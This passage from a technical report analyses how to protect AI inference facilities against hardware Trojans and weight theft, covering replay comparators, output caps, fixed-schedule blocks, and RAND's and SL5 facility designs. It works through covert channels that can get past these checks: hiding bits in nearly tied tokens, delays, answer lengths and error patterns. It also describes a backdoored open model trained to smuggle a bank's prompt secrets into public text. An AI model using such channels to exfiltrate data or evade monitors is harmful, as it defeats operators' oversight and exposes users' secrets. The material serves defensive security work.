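| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The attack escaped detection on the two models whose honest answers had the most mismatches. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a 1 TB model through the example service of 1,000 users would take about 83 years, but a 256-bit key would fit into 17 answers of 500 tokens. Software that makes results more repeatable would help, because it leaves fewer mismatches that could hide stolen data. The operator can also have a separate trusted component choose the tokens, which keeps the seed from the accelerator.

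The monitor has to learn what is normal while nothing is leaking. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would probably be dormant during that period, but if a Trojan leaks from the first day, the leak would become part of the baseline. The test runs drew at random from only 250 answers per model, so a real service with more varied prompts could behave differently.

Replay can't detect a leak that the model itself causes. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a bank that runs an open-source model on its own machines to keep its data private. An attacker has trained the model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in the bank's public texts. The trusted server would approve these texts because it would run the same weights and produce the same output.

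### The trusted server's own chip

The trusted server also needs an accelerator or processor, and this chip holds both the weights and the prompts. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a GPU with confidential computing, an ordinary processor, or several servers run by independent teams. As with any replay, a buyer worried about Trojans should choose a chip for the trusted server from a different maker than the chip it checks.

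If the warden checks answers on a second brand of accelerator, rounding differences between the two chips force it to tolerate more mismatches, which leaves the attacker more room to leak data through the answers. An exact emulator on an ordinary processor would avoid this, but it is slow. An operator could use the second accelerator to check all answers and the emulator to check a random sample.

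The trusted server could also leak the weights itself. The operator can limit this by allowing the server to send only one bit per answer, "accept" or "reject", to the guard at the exit. The example service produces about 200 answers per second, so the server could leak at most 200 bits per second, and leaking a 1 TB model would take more than 1,000 years. To leak at that rate, the server would have to reject about half of all answers, which the operator would notice immediately.

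### Timing and length

A server can also hide data in small delays, as a machine behind a data diode can in the timing of its acknowledgements. At 100 tokens per second, the delays can carry up to 100 bits per second to each user, while the text, at 0.08 bits per token, could hide only 8 bits per second. Replay doesn't detect the delays because it checks the text, not when it was sent.

An answer's length can also carry information, up to 9 bits if there are 512 possible lengths. Replay catches most signalling through length, because the marker that ends an answer is itself a token that the trusted server can check. Replay doesn't cover the number of network packets, the order in which answers finish or the wording of error messages.

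The remedy is to send output of a fixed size on a fixed schedule. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending answers at a steady pace and padding or shortening them. For example, the guard could collect each user's tokens and send them every ten seconds in a block with room for exactly 1,000, filling any unused space with zeros. The guard has to add the zeros itself, because a compromised server could hide data in its own filler. The guard should also write any error messages itself and remove extra information, such as the model's scores for each word, that would help an accomplice decode hidden data.

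Fixed blocks make the user wait up to ten seconds for the first word and use the full bandwidth even when there is nothing to send. In return, they stop a Trojan from signaling through small delays. A Trojan can still miss a block completely, but this signals at most one bit every ten seconds, a thousandth of the original rate, so a 256-bit key takes about 43 minutes to reach one account. If the schedule leaves enough time for normal delays, missed blocks will be rare, and the guard can raise an alarm when they become frequent.

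For secrets this short, it is safer to process the victim's and the accomplice's requests on separate machines. An operator can process a bank's requests on machines that serve only the bank. A Trojan there can still hide the bank's data in an answer, but the answer goes back to the bank.

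## A complete secure inference facility

No single defense protects availability, integrity and confidentiality at once, so a facility that expects attacks by states has to combine several. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the nonprofit American research institute RAND, proposes a building designed from the start to combine them. RAND intends the building to protect trained models at the same security level as the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

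### RAND's design

The proposal divides the facility into separate zones and connects them with data diodes and formally verified protocols. Suppose one link may carry only a request number and at most 8,000 tokens. Engineers can prove mathematically that the receiving circuit rejects every other message, including malformed ones nobody thought to test. Such proofs are practical only for small designs, so RAND recommends minimal, purpose-built components. Because a proof covers only the design, it can't rule out changes made at the foundry.

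RAND's public summary doesn't mention hardware Trojans or name the accelerators the facility would use. Much of the design should help against them anyway.

The facility's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most services, as RAND acknowledges. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by a RAND researcher and a consultant, list similar decisions and may describe the same project. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every feature the service could do without. They had state attackers in general in mind, but each decision would also hamper a Trojan:

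| Decision by Comer and Young | Likely effect on a Trojan |
|---|---|
| The service tolerates delays and interruptions | Answers can wait for checks and leave on a fixed schedule |
| Fixed software, no networking | Fewer ways to deliver a trigger or malicious firmware |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Fewer functions for a malicious chip to attack |
| Restricted physical inputs | Harder to bring in a receiver or an altered part |
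| Few people on site | Fewer possible accomplices |

RAND says operators can build such facilities today with proven technologies, but the combination is untested, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes first.

### The SL5 architecture

The SL5 standard is meant for a busier facility, mainly that of an AI company close to automating its own research, where people and models have to run new code all the time. Thiergart and colleagues therefore specify three nested layers. The outermost is the secured area of the building, where two cleared people must always be present. The middle layer is an air-gapped network, on which AI models can run experiments in confined machines. The innermost layer consists of the weight enclaves, which run only tested and signed code. Nobody may program interactively there, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

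The standard still relies heavily on the accelerator. Accelerators must identify one another before exchanging data, keep the host out of their memory and refuse unsigned code. The company also has to prevent composition attacks, which chain together individually harmless operations. For example, one approved program might copy a row of weights into a buffer and another might output that buffer as its result. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, but a Trojan could bypass this check.

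The standard requires different makers only for the encryptors between buildings. A company could therefore meet it with accelerators from one maker and no comparator, and a Trojan that falsifies answers might go unnoticed.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and their draft does not yet set specific bandwidth limits. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

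### Better chips or less reliance on them

The SL5 standard calls for stronger security features from chipmakers, as do supporters of confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a situation in which the model's owner, the company that runs the servers and the customer who supplies data do not trust one another. It proposes that all three rely on protected hardware. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, describes the result as cloud services in which no party has to trust another with its secrets. All three parties still have to trust the chipmaker, however.

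This approach defends against hacked hosts and dishonest administrators, which are documented threats, while nobody has confirmed a Trojan in a commercial AI chip. A security feature built into the silicon also protects every customer, including those who can't build a special facility, with little extra work.

Cankaya takes the opposite view and recommends giving very low priority to making AI accelerators that rival states can both trust. The main evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya prefers having small trusted devices supervise untrusted accelerators. Rival states need more assurance than an ordinary buyer, who might reasonably trust NVIDIA more than China does. But a buyer who fears a rogue employee at the chipmaker or the foundry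 has much the same problem.

An operator can use both approaches, and the SL5 standard partly does, since its bandwidth cap works even if the accelerator is malicious. The two approaches conflict in a few places. The standard requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and to keep their memory closed to the host. Both rules stop hackers, but they also prevent an operator who distrusts the chip from installing simpler firmware or reading the chip's memory to see what it is doing.

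The choice depends mainly on the attacker. Better chip security is more useful against criminals and dishonest administrators. If a state may have altered the chip, the operator needs protection outside the chip, because the chip's own features may be part of the attack.

### One request through an example facility

Suppose a government agency wants its analysts to ask a one-terabyte model questions about confidential documents. It buys two servers, one with eight accelerators from maker A and the other with eight from maker B. Each can hold a copy of the model. The servers are in separate shielded enclosures and have no direct connection to each other.

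The agency draws the boundary around whole servers because little data then has to cross it. MIRI estimates that even a group of racks serving thousands of tokens per second per GPU needs only a few gigabits per second to communicate with users. The much heavier traffic between accelerators stays inside the boundary.

The trusted parts are a distributor, a comparator and an exit guard, all built from simple chips that the agency commissioned from an older factory. The outgoing link carries 10 kilobits per second. Every answer leaves in a block of exactly 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits, so the link can send one every 1.7 seconds, or about 50,000 per day. The same link could serve only about six people who expect text to appear immediately, so a strict cap is much more practical when users can tolerate delay.

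**Entry.** An analyst's question crosses an inward diode to the distributor. The distributor checks its format, adds a random seed and assigns a departure time at least ten minutes later. Neither the diode nor a filter can reliably keep out a trigger hidden in the question, so the later steps must limit what the payload can do. The agency also records who sent each question.

**Generation.** The distributor forwards the question to maker A's server, which generates the answer. A Trojan there could stop the server, falsify the answer or try to send secrets out. If the server stops, the distributor detects the missing answer and the agency can switch to a spare. The answer can leave the enclosure only through a one-way fiber to the comparator. Shielding, filters and noise limit what escapes by other routes.

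A Trojan could also save one analyst's document and hide it in a later answer to another user. The agency can make this harder by wiping the server between groups of users. Cankaya describes a method that fills the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces, which leaves no room for old data. Wiping a group of racks takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. A Trojan with a few hundred bits of hidden storage could still keep an encryption key through a wipe.

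The comparator checks each answer by having maker B's server replay it with the same seed, and rejects it if the two results differ too much. A Trojan in maker B's chips could make the comparator reject good answers, which causes delays, or accept bad ones, which matters only if maker A's chips are also compromised.

Cankaya suggests making such collusion harder by having the trusted device give the checking accelerator only the inputs of a calculation, without the result that the first accelerator reported. The comparator could do this with some of the model's intermediate values. Two Trojans would then have to produce matching false values without communicating, which is possible if one attacker designed both.

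**Exit.** The guard pads the accepted answer and sends it at the assigned time. A Trojan could still hide data by choosing between nearly tied words. Rinberg and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.08 bits per token for this. At that rate, a full link would carry about 47 hidden bits per second, and stealing the model would take more than 5,000 years. The actual rate could be higher because the two servers' chips come from different makers.

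Malicious hardware could also hide data in the light itself, for example by slightly changing its wavelength. The guard prevents this by converting the light into an electrical signal and sending the answer on with its own laser. The transceivers that do this cost hundreds of dollars each, according to MIRI.

A Trojan can also communicate by causing errors. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can leak one bit and proposes investigating once faults exceed a set limit. The limit has to be low, because the choice of which answers to spoil carries information too. If an accomplice could see which ten of the day's 50,000 answers failed, the pattern could encode about 134 bits, more than half of a 256-bit key. The comparator should therefore repeat failed requests inside the facility. If the repeat succeeds within ten minutes, the answer still leaves on time and nobody outside learns of the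 fault.

### Where the goals conflict

Adding maker B protects against false answers but gives a second company's chips access to the weights. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. AI companies already face this problem. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025.

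Using chips from a second maker can nearly double the chance that a Trojan has access to the weights. The danger rises by less than that in the example facility, because no text from the checking server leaves the building. The server can at most influence which answers the comparator accepts.

Physical leaks are a bigger concern because each server has its own radio emissions and power cables. If each enclosure leaked 900 bits per second by radio and another 900 through power cables, as in the earlier examples, one server would need about 141 years to leak the model. Two servers sending different halves would need about 70 years, or just over four if they compressed the model 16-fold. The thief would need working receivers nearby the whole time, which guards and inspections should make difficult. The agency should still improve the shielding before tightening the cap on answers further.

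A small facility could do without a second chip maker by having trusted processors check the matrix multiplications. If each processor ran at the speed of the laptop that Merbaum and colleagues tested, keeping up with a full link would take roughly 40 to 85 of them, plus more for the prompts. The processors would also need access to the model, so the agency would have to trust them with it or isolate them as strictly as the accelerators.

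Availability also conflicts with integrity. If all of maker A's chips stop, maker B's server can still write answers, but no independent server can check them. The agency then has to suspend the service or release unchecked answers, perhaps with a warning. A third maker would solve this but add another company whose chips can read the weights. The SL5 standard has a similar problem with its paired encryptors, which block all traffic when one fails. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for them as an open question.

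### What it costs and who could use it

RAND's summary and the SL5 standard don't give a price for a complete facility. At $30,000 per accelerator, the chips in the agency's second server add about $240,000, which is probably little compared with the cost of guards, vetted staff and a special building. Full checking is much more expensive for a large service. If replay takes 23 to 71 percent as much computing time as generation, as estimated earlier, a service with 10,000 accelerators would need another 2,300 to 7,100 of equal speed, costing $69 million to $213 million.

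Inspection can also be expensive. MIRI estimates that dismantling or destroying ten racks would use up hardware worth tens of millions of dollars each time. Its shielding and monitoring equipment costs much less.

RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency can probably accept a ten-minute wait and a model that rarely changes. An emergency service could use the facility to plan evacuations, but not to advise a dispatcher during a call. The service would also need more spare capacity than Comer and Young's version, which allows interruptions. An AI company could use the SL5 architecture for internal research, though its engineers could experiment with the weights much less freely.

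Most of these restrictions would be unacceptable to a hospital, an ordinary business or the operator of a public chatbot. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets a more realistic target of 262 controls that an organization could introduce within six to 12 months. SL3 covers organized crime and insiders, so it is no substitute for SL5 against a state that can tamper with chips. A hospital, business or chatbot operator can still restrict the accelerator's access to host memory, close unused connections and check a sample of answers on another maker's chip.

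### Remaining risks

Even the agency's facility would not stop every payload:

| Payload | Main defense | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chips | A server from another maker and switched-off spares | A shared Trojan stops both makers' chips, or answers go out unchecked |
| Slow the chips | Regular test jobs timed by an outside clock | A slow decline looks like ordinary wear |
| Falsify answers | Replay on the other maker's chips | Nearly tied words, or matching Trojans in both chips |
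| Leak the weights in answers | Capped output and replay | A very slow leak, faster if the comparator tolerates many mismatches |
| Leak the weights by radio, power line or sound | Shielding, filters, noise and guards | A hidden receiver collects data for years, and the defenses are untested |
| Leak a key or a short document | Separate machines, memory wiping and replay | At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into seven 500-token answers |
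| Signal through errors or delays | Retries inside the facility and fixed departure times | Repeated faults still reduce capacity |
| Attack the guard or comparator | One-way links and a small, verified design | A flaw or Trojan in the trusted parts themselves |
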